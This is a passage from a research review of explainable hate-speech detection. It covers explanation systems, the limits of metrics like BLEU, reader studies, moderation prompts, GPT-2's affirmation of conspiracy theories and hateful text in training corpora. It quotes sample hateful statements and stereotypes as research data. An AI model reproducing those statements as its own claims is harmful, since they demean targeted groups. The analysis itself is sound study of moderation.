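When the researchers reversed the "severe toxicity" tag on SBIC posts, BLEU rose from 64.9 to 74.6, the best score in the study. Few of the posts are severely toxic, so the reversal gave most of them a false tag. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the tag pushes the model towards blunter statements. Whatever the reason, the improvement with false information is a reason to doubt BLEU as a measure of explanation quality.

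Tox-BART's explanations are blunt. For one SBIC joke, it generated "black people are thieves" without identifying this as a stereotype. GPT-3.5 generated "Racist stereotype about black people", which leaves out what the stereotype is. On a sample of 17 posts, Tox-BART's explanations received an average toxicity score of 0.89 out of 1 from an automated detector, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5's. Yadav and colleagues want explicit statements because these help moderators, and say that only moderators should see them.

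Newer work suggests that knowledge does help if the search finds the right passage. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B explain implicitly misogynistic posts using Wikipedia, slang entries from Wiktionary, or two books on misogyny and anti-feminism. For Wikipedia, the system looks up the people and events that a post names and keeps only the sentences closest in meaning to the post.

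One Italian comment concerned Elena Cecchettin, who spoke publicly after her sister was murdered by an ex-boyfriend in 2023. The comment called for dignified silence instead of a spectacle. Without the Wikipedia page, the model wrote that women "are exploited to attract audiences and attention". With the page, it identified the actual insult, that women who speak publicly about their suffering "are not dignified".

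Two of the researchers compared the explanations without knowing which system had written them. In both Italian and English, they preferred the ones based on retrieved text. Adding passages from the books raised detection recall from 89.1% to 92.3% on 1,120 Italian comments, but lowered it from 96.6% to 72.3% on 2,344 English posts. Both collections contain only misogynistic posts, so these figures don't show how many harmless posts the system would flag.

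The posts themselves may explain part of the difference between the languages. The Italian comments respond to news stories and often name people, so the system found a Wikipedia passage for 87.4% of the comments, compared with 3.4% of the English posts. With an English prompt, showing the model the headline above an Italian comment, which a platform already has, raised recall from 77.1% to 89.1%.

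### A vocabulary and a language model together

*Explain the Flag*, the 2026 system from Liartis and colleagues, bases part of its explanation on a dictionary entry that people can inspect. The system runs two checks, one with the vocabulary of derogatory terms and one without it, and each produces its own explanation.

The vocabulary check first reduces each word to its dictionary form to match plurals and other endings. If the check finds a listed term, a language model receives the post and the term's description. The model picks the meaning that fits the post, considers both a hateful and a neutral reading, decides between them, and explains the decision in under 100 words, using the wording of the description. Its instructions are to assume a harmless meaning when the meaning is very hard to determine.

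In the other check, the model receives the post, a definition of hate speech and a list of 12 characteristics, such as religion and disability. Its explanation must cover what influenced the decision, which characteristics the post targets and anything ambiguous, with quotations where necessary.

If only one check flags the post, the system returns that check's explanation. If both do, a language model merges their explanations into one short paragraph, with instructions to reuse the existing text and remove repetition. The prompt includes an example that merges an explanation of a sexist slur with an explanation of an anti-Muslim slur.

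This design has two weaknesses. The merging prompt contains the two explanations but not the post, so the model can't correct a misreading in either explanation. And when the checks give different results, the reader sees only the case for flagging, though a moderator would want to know if one check indicated that the writer was quoting someone else.

Liartis and colleagues tested the system on 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets. About half of the English and French tweets were hateful, as were 38% of the Greek ones. Eighteen people who work with online safety and digital rights organisations labelled the tweets, with three people labelling each one. The researchers ran the system with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with smaller models based on Llama. The table gives F1 scores measured against the majority label.

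| Language and model | Vocabulary check only | Check without vocabulary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 44 | 84 | 90 |
| English, Llama-based | 50 | 82 | 82 |
| French, Claude | 45 | 91 | 93 |
| French, Llama-based | 52 | 67 | 81 |
| Greek, Claude | 44 | 81 | 83 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 46 | 80 | 84 |

The vocabulary check misses most hate speech when used alone, but adding it to the other check usually helps. For Claude in English, adding it raised recall from 76% to 89% and lowered precision by only one point. The small French model gained the most, probably because it recognized fewer of the terms. But on the Greek tweets where all the annotators agreed and none was unsure, Claude scored 85% without the vocabulary and 84% with it.

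These gains say little about insinuations in ordinary words, which only the check without the vocabulary can catch and explain.

The paper says that the combined system outperforms models without a vocabulary, but its figures support this only for detection. Annotators gave the combined system's explanations average ratings of about 4 out of 5 or higher in English and French, and lower ratings in Greek. They didn't rate explanations from the model alone, so the ratings don't show whether the vocabulary improved them.

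Liartis and colleagues also had to use a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B for English and French, because safety training made the standard version too restricted to do the task. Training a model to avoid hateful language may also prevent it from explaining such language.

### Three formats for the output

The early systems and Tox-BART write only the statement that a post implies, while HARE, SMARTER and Explain the Flag write out their reasoning. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* uses a third format, which names the rule that a post breaks and marks the words that break it. The table applies each format, with invented wording, to the post about the best places to live.

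| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare implied statement | Non-white people make places worse. |
| Reasoned paragraph | The post says that good places have white majorities and that this is not chance. It gives no cause, which invites readers to conclude that white people build better places than others do. |
| Policy rule with marked text | Rule: do not present a protected group as inferior. Marked text: "not a coincidence", "majority white". Target group: not named. |

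A bare statement of what a post implies is quick to read and easy to compare with a human answer, so it is popular in research. But it doesn't show a moderator how the model got from the post to the statement, or show the poster which words got the post flagged. It also reads as if the system were making the hateful claim itself.

A paragraph can show the inference, so a reader can find the step that fails. If the post came from a historian, the moderator could see that the last sentence of the example doesn't follow. But a free-form paragraph may leave out something essential. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) cites an earlier proposal that every explanation should give the writer's intent, the abusive words and the target. It notes that prompting a model for free text doesn't guarantee any of these.

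One way to make a model cover each point is to give each its own field. *HateMirage* (2026), a dataset of hateful comments built on misinformation, has separate fields for the target, the intent and the implication. This makes omissions obvious, though it doesn't ensure that the content is correct.

In the policy format used in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022), each guideline in a policy has its own set of blanks, which the model fills with words from the post. For instance, a rule against comparing a group to animals might have one blank for the group and one for the comparison. If the model can't fill the blanks, there is reason to doubt that the post breaks the rule.

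That works well for open attacks but poorly for implicit ones, which may leave nothing to mark. The post about the best places to live never mentions the people it demeans, so a strict system would clear it, while a looser one would mark "majority white", which doesn't explain the insult. *HateXScore* (2026), which scores the reasoning in explanations, found that for implicit hate, a model must both pick the right words and connect them to the target group.

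Current models can also quote the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has a model decide on a post, then asks it for a two- or three-sentence explanation and exact quotations from the policy. A program can easily check that the quotations appear in the policy, but it is harder to check that they were the reason for the decision, since the model picks them afterwards.

The model may also pick the wrong rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two systems on Facebook's hate speech policy, which the benchmark divides into 41 rules, and both were far from perfect at naming the exact rule. A poster who is told the wrong rule may appeal an accusation the platform never meant to make.

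In the European Union, a notice to the poster must name the rule and give the reason the post falls under it. For implicit hate speech, the policy format supplies the rule, but the notice also needs a sentence or two explaining how the rule applies to words that look harmless.

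## Judging explanations by scores and by readers' decisions

Researchers scored most of these explanation systems with BLEU, which compares a model's sentence with an annotator's. It takes seconds to compute and doesn't require anyone to read the output. But the evidence that scores rise when explanations improve is weak.

### Comparing the wording

BLEU counts the words and short phrases in the generated sentence that also occur in the human one:

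BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of generated words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word phrases that match, and so on up to phrases of N words. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the generated sentence is shorter than the human one. BLEU-1 uses single words only. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose an annotator writes that the remark about lowering standards to hire more women implies "women are less qualified". If a model writes "women are more qualified", three of its four words match, so BLEU-1 is 75, although the sentence means the opposite. If the model writes "female candidates lack the skills", no words match, so BLEU-1 is 0, although the meaning is right.

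BLEURT measures similarity using a version of BERT trained on sentence pairs that people had rated, so that it predicts the rating a person would give a new pair. It can learn that "female candidates" and "women" mean nearly the same thing, and should score that last sentence well above zero. It may still overrate "women are more qualified", which differs from the human-written sentence by one word.

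In the Chain of Explanation study, Huang and colleagues compared 11 automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations by their best model, BART. Raters judged how clear each explanation was and how informative it was about why the tweet was hateful. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the ratings, which is 1 if both put the explanations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. BERTScore compares the word vectors of the generated explanation and the reference explanation.

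| Score | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.41 |

BLEURT did best of the 11 scores, but its squared correlation implies that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how raters ranked informativeness. BLEU-1 accounts for about a tenth. The choice of score can also change a conclusion. When Huang and colleagues removed the guiding phrases from BART's prompt, BLEU-1 fell by about two points, which suggests that the phrases help, but BLEURT rose slightly, from 54.9 to 55.5.

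Part of the problem is that the raters disagree with each other. Huang and colleagues first used crowd workers, whose agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.14. They then hired three experienced research assistants to rate 100 explanations, and dropped the 32 on which consensus was too hard to reach. Agreement on the remaining 68 was 0.35, and would presumably have been lower across all 100. No automatic score can follow the ratings closely when the raters differ this much.

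On average, the assistants rated human-written explanations 5.20 out of 7 for informativeness and BART's explanations 4.48. For clarity, the averages were 4.53 and 4.34. These gaps are rough estimates because the assistants agreed so little in their ratings.

Some automatic scores look much better at ranking whole systems. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) had 15 AI researchers rate explanations from four small open models, including Llama 2, with various prompts and kinds of training. On Latent Hatred, ranking the systems by BERTScore gave a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.27 for BLEU. Averaging over many explanations removes much of the noise, so BERTScore may be good enough for choosing between two systems. But a moderator needs to know whether a particular explanation is right, and these correlations don't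 show that any score is reliable for that.

The experts also rejected 38.6% of the reference explanations, the supposedly correct answers used to score the models' explanations. These references put annotators' implied statements from Latent Hatred and highlighted words from HateXplain into a fixed template. A model can therefore score well by reproducing a bad reference and lose points by improving on it, as GPT-2 did when it corrected an annotator's mistake about the target group.

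Seeing real examples lowered the experts' opinion of explanations in general. Their average ratings of a system that explains its labels fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. The most common complaint was faulty logic, and two of the 15 experts reported stereotypes or other cultural bias in the explanations. The group was small and the models are now outdated, but the models' BLEU scores would not have revealed these faults.

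### ChatGPT compared with the annotators

People can also rate explanations directly. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, took 100 tweets from Latent Hatred and collected ratings of the implied statements written by annotators and of one-sentence explanations by the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Raters found ChatGPT's explanations clearer, with an average of 5.39 out of 7 against 4.68 for the annotators' statements. The two did not differ significantly in informativeness.

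The comparison favours ChatGPT because the annotators filled in a short pattern that starts with the name of a group, while ChatGPT wrote a full sentence about the post. One Twitter user asked whether identitarianism, a far-right movement, had a better future than the "alt right" label. The annotator's entry was that non-white people are enemies. Without more context, a reader can't easily see how that follows from the tweet, even if the annotator understood it correctly.

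ChatGPT did no better on this tweet when Huang and colleagues asked it the same question in three separate chats. The first answer was that the case was unclear, the second that the post was hateful because it promoted a white-centred future, and the third that the post was not hateful because it only discussed two ideologies. Each answer came with a reason that fitted it, so a moderator who saw only one would have had no sign that the model could also justify a different answer.

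### Plausible reasons and real ones

A plausible explanation convinces the reader, while a faithful one gives the reasons that produced the model's label. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, even when it is right about the post. Suppose a detector flags the post about good places to live because it contains the word "white", and a model then correctly explains the insinuation. The moderator will conclude that the system can recognize insinuations. If the detector wrongly flags a news report about white voters the next day, the earlier explanation gives the moderator a good reason to trust that flag.

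*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of its own decisions may not be faithful. The model writes them by the same process it uses to make predictions, and has no separate record of how it reached the label. Asking for an explanation may also change the label, because the request alters the prompt. The paper adds that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations, partly because a model can answer differently each time, as ChatGPT did about identitarianism. One run therefore can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

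In their 2025 study of wrongly flagged comments, Wang and colleagues hoped that GPT's explanations would show what had caused its mistakes, but found them generic and uninformative. For "I hope you have no children in school", GPT wrote that the commenter was probably insulting someone's parenting or intelligence, and it could have written something similar about almost any curt remark.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because its example answer attributed a comment to a conservative engaged in online bullying. GPT's answers closely follow the example's wording, with "is toxic because" followed by a guess about the person. The experiment shows that the explanations didn't help find the cause of the errors, but it doesn't prove that GPT had another reason that it left out.

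A more direct test is to change the post. If the explanation is that the label depends on a certain word, a researcher can remove the word and see whether the label changes. This works for a slur, but an insinuation is not a separate word or phrase that the researcher can delete. Removing "majority white" from the post about good places to live changes its topic, so a changed label wouldn't show whether the model had understood the original.

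Changing words still helps find detectors that react to the name of a group, which is a common fault. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compares two ways to check whether a hate speech label depended on bias or stereotypes: measuring each word's influence on the label and asking a language model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, judged only 86 of 4,000 predictions biased. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better when asked, but measuring the influence of words was more reliable overall. A platform could run such a check alongside a written explanation. If most of the score came from the word "Jewish", the moderator would know to distrust the explanation.

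Researchers can also check whether a model stands by its reasons. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked three Llama models and Ministral 8B whether posts were toxic and why. They then showed each model its own list of reasons and asked whether it was enough to justify the label. When the model had called a post toxic, they also showed it each reason separately and asked whether that one was enough. They scored the answers about single reasons roughly as follows:

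reason sufficiency = w × confidence in the answer × (1 − new information in any added reasons)

The weight w is 1 if the model rates the reason as sufficient, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0.1 if it rates the reason as insufficient. Llama 3.3 70B treated its complete list as sufficient for more than 90% of posts, but its average for single reasons was about 0.1 out of 1. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.36 for single reasons, but its answers about the complete lists were inconsistent. It rated them as sufficient for 40–60% of posts, yet added further reasons at least 80% of the time.

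Mothilal and colleagues argue that each reason for calling a post toxic should be sufficient alone, since one violation is enough to make a post unsafe. That works for a post with two slurs, but it is a poor rule for implicit hate speech, where the insult often depends on several parts that look harmless. For example, "the post mentions white majorities" and "the post says this is no coincidence" are weak reasons unless they are combined. Llama 3.3 70B may therefore have been right to call single reasons insufficient. The contradictions in the 8B model's answers are stronger evidence of a fault. But even a perfectly consistent model could give reasons that had nothing to do with its label.

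Of the 15 experts whom Di Bonaventura and colleagues surveyed, 11 wanted an explanation that makes sense to a human reader, and 3 wanted a faithful one, which matches the model's reasoning. The first kind may be enough for a moderator who treats the explanation as a suggestion and checks it against the post. A developer looking for the cause of a false positive also needs the explanation to be faithful, as does a user to whom the platform must explain why it removed their post.

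### Whether readers notice a wrong explanation

Explanations of mistaken labels can still be well written. Liartis and colleagues had 18 annotators rate the explanations' content and fluency out of 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's English explanations averaged 4.24 for content and 4.66 for fluency. In Greek, where the system made more false positives, content fell to 3.35 but fluency only to 4.12. When the system wrongly flagged a post, its explanation tended to include irrelevant details to justify the decision. Annotators also complained that some explanations exaggerated a post's toxicity.

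These annotators knew the subject and were looking for faults. To find out how explanations affect ordinary readers, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,400 people in the United States for *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. The study used 100 tweets from HateXplain, and the dataset's own annotators had disagreed about half of them. For every tweet, GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it was not, regardless of the true label. It also wrote a longer, step-by-step version of each.

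Different groups of people, shown different explanations or none, rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5. The table gives their average ratings, split by the tweets' HateXplain label.

| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
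| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |

An explanation usually moved readers towards the side it argued for. Short explanations of why a tweet was hateful made harmless tweets seem more hateful, but had no effect on hateful tweets, which readers already considered hateful. This is a problem for a moderation tool because a detector on a real platform flags far more harmless posts than hateful ones, so a moderator would mostly read explanations that make harmless posts seem hateful.

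Readers were also poor at telling which explanation to believe. For harmless tweets, they rated the short explanation of why the tweet was hateful as more persuasive (3.37 out of 5) than the correct one (3.03). They did better on some tweets. In one, the writer suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 argued that this played down Nazi ideology, but readers gave that argument only 2.0 for persuasiveness, against 4.0 for the argument that the tweet was harmless.

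Wang and colleagues report that explanations led readers to misjudge about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged when the majority label from three readers who saw an explanation differed from the majority label from three other readers who saw none. Some of those labels would have differed even without explanations, because each group had only three readers and people often disagreed about these tweets. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations misled people.

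Showing both sides kept the averages close to those without any explanation, but many individual labels still changed with the short versions. Fewer changed with the step-by-step versions, but these averaged 173 words for the pair, compared with 75 for the short pair. Of the 300 people who saw the step-by-step pair, 69 rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. They may have read only the argument that the tweet was hateful, which came first. Moderators with hundreds of posts to check are unlikely to read long explanations more thoroughly.

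The ChatGPT study from the same year also measured changes in readers' judgments. Of 795 tweets that Latent Hatred's annotators had labelled implicitly hateful, ChatGPT labelled 636 hateful. Huang and colleagues showed the other 159 to crowd workers and scored their answers from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful). The average was −0.41 for the tweet alone, −0.52 with ChatGPT's explanation and 0.29 with the annotator's implied statement.

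Huang and colleagues conclude that the human statements were less convincing, because 0.29 is closer to zero. But the human statements moved the average by 0.70, and ChatGPT's explanations by only 0.11. They call the smaller shift highly significant, but the test statistic they give is far too large for that difference and may belong to another comparison. The larger shift is unsurprising, since a crowd worker who reads a vague tweet next to a bluntly racist sentence will probably judge the tweet by the sentence. This experiment can't show whether the statements helped readers see what the tweets meant or misled them because the annotators had read too much into the tweets.

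### When explanations help

The BIASX experiment shows what good explanations can achieve on posts that people find hard. Zhang and colleagues divided 454 participants into four groups, which saw no explanation, only the name of the target group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or one written by the researchers. Of the 30 posts, 10 were easy, 10 were toxic posts a classifier had missed, and 10 were harmless posts it had flagged. The hard toxic posts included "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!"

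The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 on hard harmless posts. The paper's headline figure for GPT-3.5's explanations is a gain of 2.4 points on hard toxic posts, but its detailed results don't support that. Accuracy on these posts was 64.1% with the researchers' explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. If the 64.1% includes the 7.2-point gain, people with no explanation scored 56.9%, about the same as those given GPT-3.5's explanations.

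The average does not show that GPT-3.5's explanations helped participants judge some posts and misled them on others. GPT-3.5 was right about only six of the 10 hard toxic posts. On one implicitly toxic post, 55.4% of participants judged correctly without an explanation, but only 39.8% did when GPT-3.5's explanation said the post was harmless. On a post that insulted transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation was right and raised accuracy by 20.5 points, slightly more than the researchers' explanation did.

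Explanations can mislead readers, but even correct ones often failed to persuade them. More than a third of judgments on hard toxic posts were wrong, even though the researchers' explanation had given the answer. Some participants may not have read it, and others may have disagreed with the researchers about what is toxic.

Explanations also slowed readers down, raising the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Readers who saw only the name of the target group took almost as long, and 56% of them found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. A label such as "women" seems to leave readers with the hard part, which is working out the insult.

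### Professional moderators

Professional moderators know the rules and see similar posts every day, so they may need less help. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three formats. One format showed only the post. Another added the general text of the rule it supposedly broke. The third marked the relevant words and labelled each one, for example as the target or a dehumanising comparison.

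The general rule text had no measurable effect on speed. Marked words saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes in four hours. Nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 didn't change and three became slower. All three had started with the marked posts, so they may have still been getting used to the task. Accuracy stayed the same in every format.

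In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the marked posts, and 15 said they had used the markings consistently. Only two said they had consistently used the general rule text, while 20 had looked at it only when in doubt and three had ignored it.

These explanations came from a human-annotated dataset and were much better than a model could have produced at the time, when the best model for this format had an F1 score of 53%. The researchers simulated a better model by giving 80% of the posts correct explanations and 10% wrong ones, and the Remaining 10% of posts broke no rule. Accuracy didn't fall on the posts with errors, which suggests that experienced moderators are harder to mislead than crowd workers. But some of the posts were open attacks, such as one that called Black people demons, and an implicit post contains less that an explanation can mark.

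### Relying on answers, right or wrong

Experiments with newer models outside hate speech had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had used GPT-4o to prepare both correct and wrong answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

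| Added to the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People agreed with wrong answers more often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

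Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the gap may be partly due to those particular questions.

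Unlike these participants, a moderator has the post in front of them and can check whether it contains the words that the explanation quotes. A claim about coded language is harder to check if the moderator has never seen the code. A link to a dictionary entry or a news report might have the same effect here as sources had with Theta's answers, and systems that search a vocabulary or Wikipedia already have something to link to. Kim and colleagues' results make this worth testing, but a source often can't settle the meaning of an insinuation the way it can settle a factual question.

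### Warning people before they post

Explanations could also reach the writer before anyone else sees the post. The best evidence on such warnings comes from a Twitter trial in early 2021, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). The trial randomly assigned 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply to receive prompts or not. When users in the prompt group pressed "Reply" on an offensive message, Twitter showed them the text again and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

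Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over six weeks, the group that received prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the other group's 6.20. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompts didn't drive people out of conversations. As users saw more prompts, they became more likely to send their replies unchanged, which suggests that part of the effect came from novelty.

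The prompt, meant for people who post in anger and regret it later, didn't explain what was wrong with the reply. The detector looked for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks, and annotators agreed that 95% of the replies it flagged were toxic. A warning that spells out a post's hidden meaning, as ElSherief and colleagues propose, would be harder to make effective. Some writers chose their indirect wording deliberately and already know what it means. Others meant no harm, and at current false-positive rates they would receive many of the warnings.

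Explaining after a removal may help too. Katsaros and colleagues cite earlier work in which Reddit users who received a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT models after moderators in seven communities had removed their toxic comments. The invitations went out between August 2023 and April 2024. Depending on the group, the chatbot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged reflection.

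About 12% of the people contacted responded, and 893 took part. In a sample of 150 conversations, 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and 21% of the conversations included hostility. Over the following month, the people who had talked to a chatbot didn't behave significantly better than a control group. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbots may have reached mainly those who would have behaved better anyway. The trial makes a large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a reduction as small as the 6.4% that Twitter measured with more than 200,000 people, because it had far too few participants, spread over six groups, to detect one.

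## What models absorb from hateful and conspiracy text in training

An explanation can contain a hateful claim that neither the post nor the annotator made. For example, BART's explanation of a tweet about illegal immigrants was that they are taking over society. BART may have learned that idea from the hateful posts that Huang and colleagues used to fine-tune it, or from the much larger amount of general text used in pretraining. Either way, the idea would be an absorbed association, which is a link, learned from training text, between a group and a negative trait or conspiracy theory.

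### Conspiracy theories in GPT-2

Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, tested whether GPT-2 had learned conspiracy theories. They had no access to its training data, so they judged by the text it generated. They collected 257 Wikipedia pages on conspiracy topics, asked ten crowd workers about each, and kept the 17 topics for which at least six workers had heard of a conspiracy theory. These included the September 11 attacks, the moon landing, the Illuminati, climate change and the Holocaust.

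For each topic, the researchers wrote a neutral opening such as "The Holocaust is". If the topic's name revealed the theory, they changed it, so "Flat Earth" became "The Earth is". GPT-2 continued each opening 20 times, for up to 50 tokens, producing 340 texts per version of the model.

Seven crowd workers then compared each text with a summary of the known theories on its topic. A text gained a point for each vote that it affirmed a theory and lost a point for each vote against. It needed two points to go forward, so at least five workers had to vote that it affirmed a theory. The researchers checked those texts again themselves.

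A text counted only if it affirmed the theory, so "The Earth is flat" counted but a sentence calling the flat Earth a conspiracy theory did not. The result therefore measures how often GPT-2 presented a theory as true. A model that could describe every theory on the list would still score zero if it never affirmed one.

The table gives the results for three sizes of GPT-2. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

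| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters | Texts affirming a theory | Approximate number out of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 762 million | Nearly 10% | 33 |
| Medium | 345 million | About half as many | 17 |
| Small | 117 million | Just over 1% | 4 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that larger models retain more of their training text. That is likely, but larger models also write more coherently, and some of the small model's texts may have been too muddled to affirm anything.

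### Temperature

These results come from GPT-2's default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how far a model sticks to its likeliest next words. The model gives every possible next word a score z, and the temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(z / T) / Σ over all words of exp(z′ / T)

Suppose a model has only two options for the next word after "The Earth is", and at a temperature (T) of 1 it gives "round" a probability of 60% and "flat" 40%. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the more likely word, so "round" rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and 84% at T = 0.25.

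The large GPT-2 model generally affirmed more conspiracy theories as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely text rarer, so for some topics a conspiracy theory was among GPT-2's most likely outputs. The increase occurred for UFOs, the September 11 attacks, the flat Earth, the Illuminati, the moon landing and the Holocaust.

The share fell slightly with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. That result is weak because the 20 texts on each topic would have been identical, leaving only 17 different texts to judge.

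### Memorised, generalised or invented

Levy and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can come to write a conspiracy theory:

- Memorised text appears word for word in the training data.
- Generalised text has no exact match there but follows the same ideas.
- Invented text, which they call hallucinated, is false but follows no existing theory about the topic.

The results label both memorised and generalised text as "memorised" and give no separate counts, because telling the two apart would require the training data. The 10% should exclude most invented theories, because a text had to match a known theory to count.

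If a model has memorised a sentence, a developer could find the source and delete it. This is harder when the model has generalised an idea, because the idea may come from thousands of pages, none of which contains the sentence the model wrote. An implied statement such as "immigrants are taking over society" is more likely to be generalised than memorised, because many people have expressed the idea in different words.

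The researchers also tried to detect memorisation automatically. They had GPT-2 complete the sentence "The conspiracy theory is that" 5,000 times at each of three temperatures, then searched Google for each theory and measured how much its wording overlapped with the first page of results. The theories whose words GPT-2 assigned the highest probability tended to overlap most. The correlation was strong at low temperatures and much weaker at a temperature of 1, where GPT-2 may have invented more of the theories.

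This is only indirect evidence of memorisation. GPT-2 will assign a high probability to a short, common phrase, and the phrase will be easy to find on Google, whether or not the conspiracy theory was in the model's training data.

The study is also limited as a guide to hate speech because most of its topics, such as UFOs and the death of Marilyn Monroe, have no target group. The Holocaust is the clear exception, and one sample text called it a lie. GPT-2 had none of the later training that teaches a chatbot what to refuse, and the researchers never asked it to explain a post.

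### How much hateful text the training data contains

Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up versions of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify a million pages from each of the three, separating pages that promote hate or violence from pages that discuss them neutrally, such as news reports and histories.

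| Collection | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses it neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The percentages are small, but the collections are huge. In a billion pages, 0.3% is three million.

C4 and FineWeb drop pages that contain words from a list of hateful and sexual terms, yet their share of hateful pages is no smaller than Common Crawl's. One reason is that the cleaning also removes many shopping pages, which leaves proportionally more pages about news and society. Another is probably that a word list misses hate speech that contains no slurs, as Twitch's AutoMod does.

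On 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 61% of those promoting hate or violence, and 73% of its flags were correct. Many of its mistakes were on pages that only reported someone else's hateful statement. About 9% of the test pages promoted hate or violence, a far higher share than on the web, so a larger share of its flags in the audit may be wrong.

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that a 2021 audit found a much higher figure, 2–6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues point out that the audit relied on keywords. Adding their own two columns together gives totals of 1.4% to 3.8%, so much of the gap may be pages that mention hate speech without promoting it.

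Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search engine for the filtered text used to train a Swiss language model, covering 1.5 terabytes in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. They searched it for terms from a dictionary of slurs and insults. Exact searches for German terms found an average of 5,290 documents each, and the averages for French and Italian were similar.

Their examples show why such counts are hard to interpret. A search for one German phrase on the list, roughly "shut your face", returned a dictionary of translations and a shop selling mugs. The top results for "vaccines cause autism" in an English collection included pages that argue for the claim and pages that debunk it, so a model trained on such a collection is trained on both kinds of page.

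None of these audits counts implicit hate speech separately, and GPT-4o might well miss a page like the post about the best places to live.

### How models respond to hateful text

Mendu and colleagues also tested how base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, continue such text. They took 10,376 passages from the web, cut each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families complete them.

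The continuation promoted hate or violence in 7.3% of cases when the opening did not, and in 64.8% when the opening already did. GPT-4o labelled the opening and continuation together, so the higher figure could include harmless continuations of hateful openings. The 7.3% is better evidence that these models can introduce hateful content themselves, although the researchers chose the cuts to elicit it.

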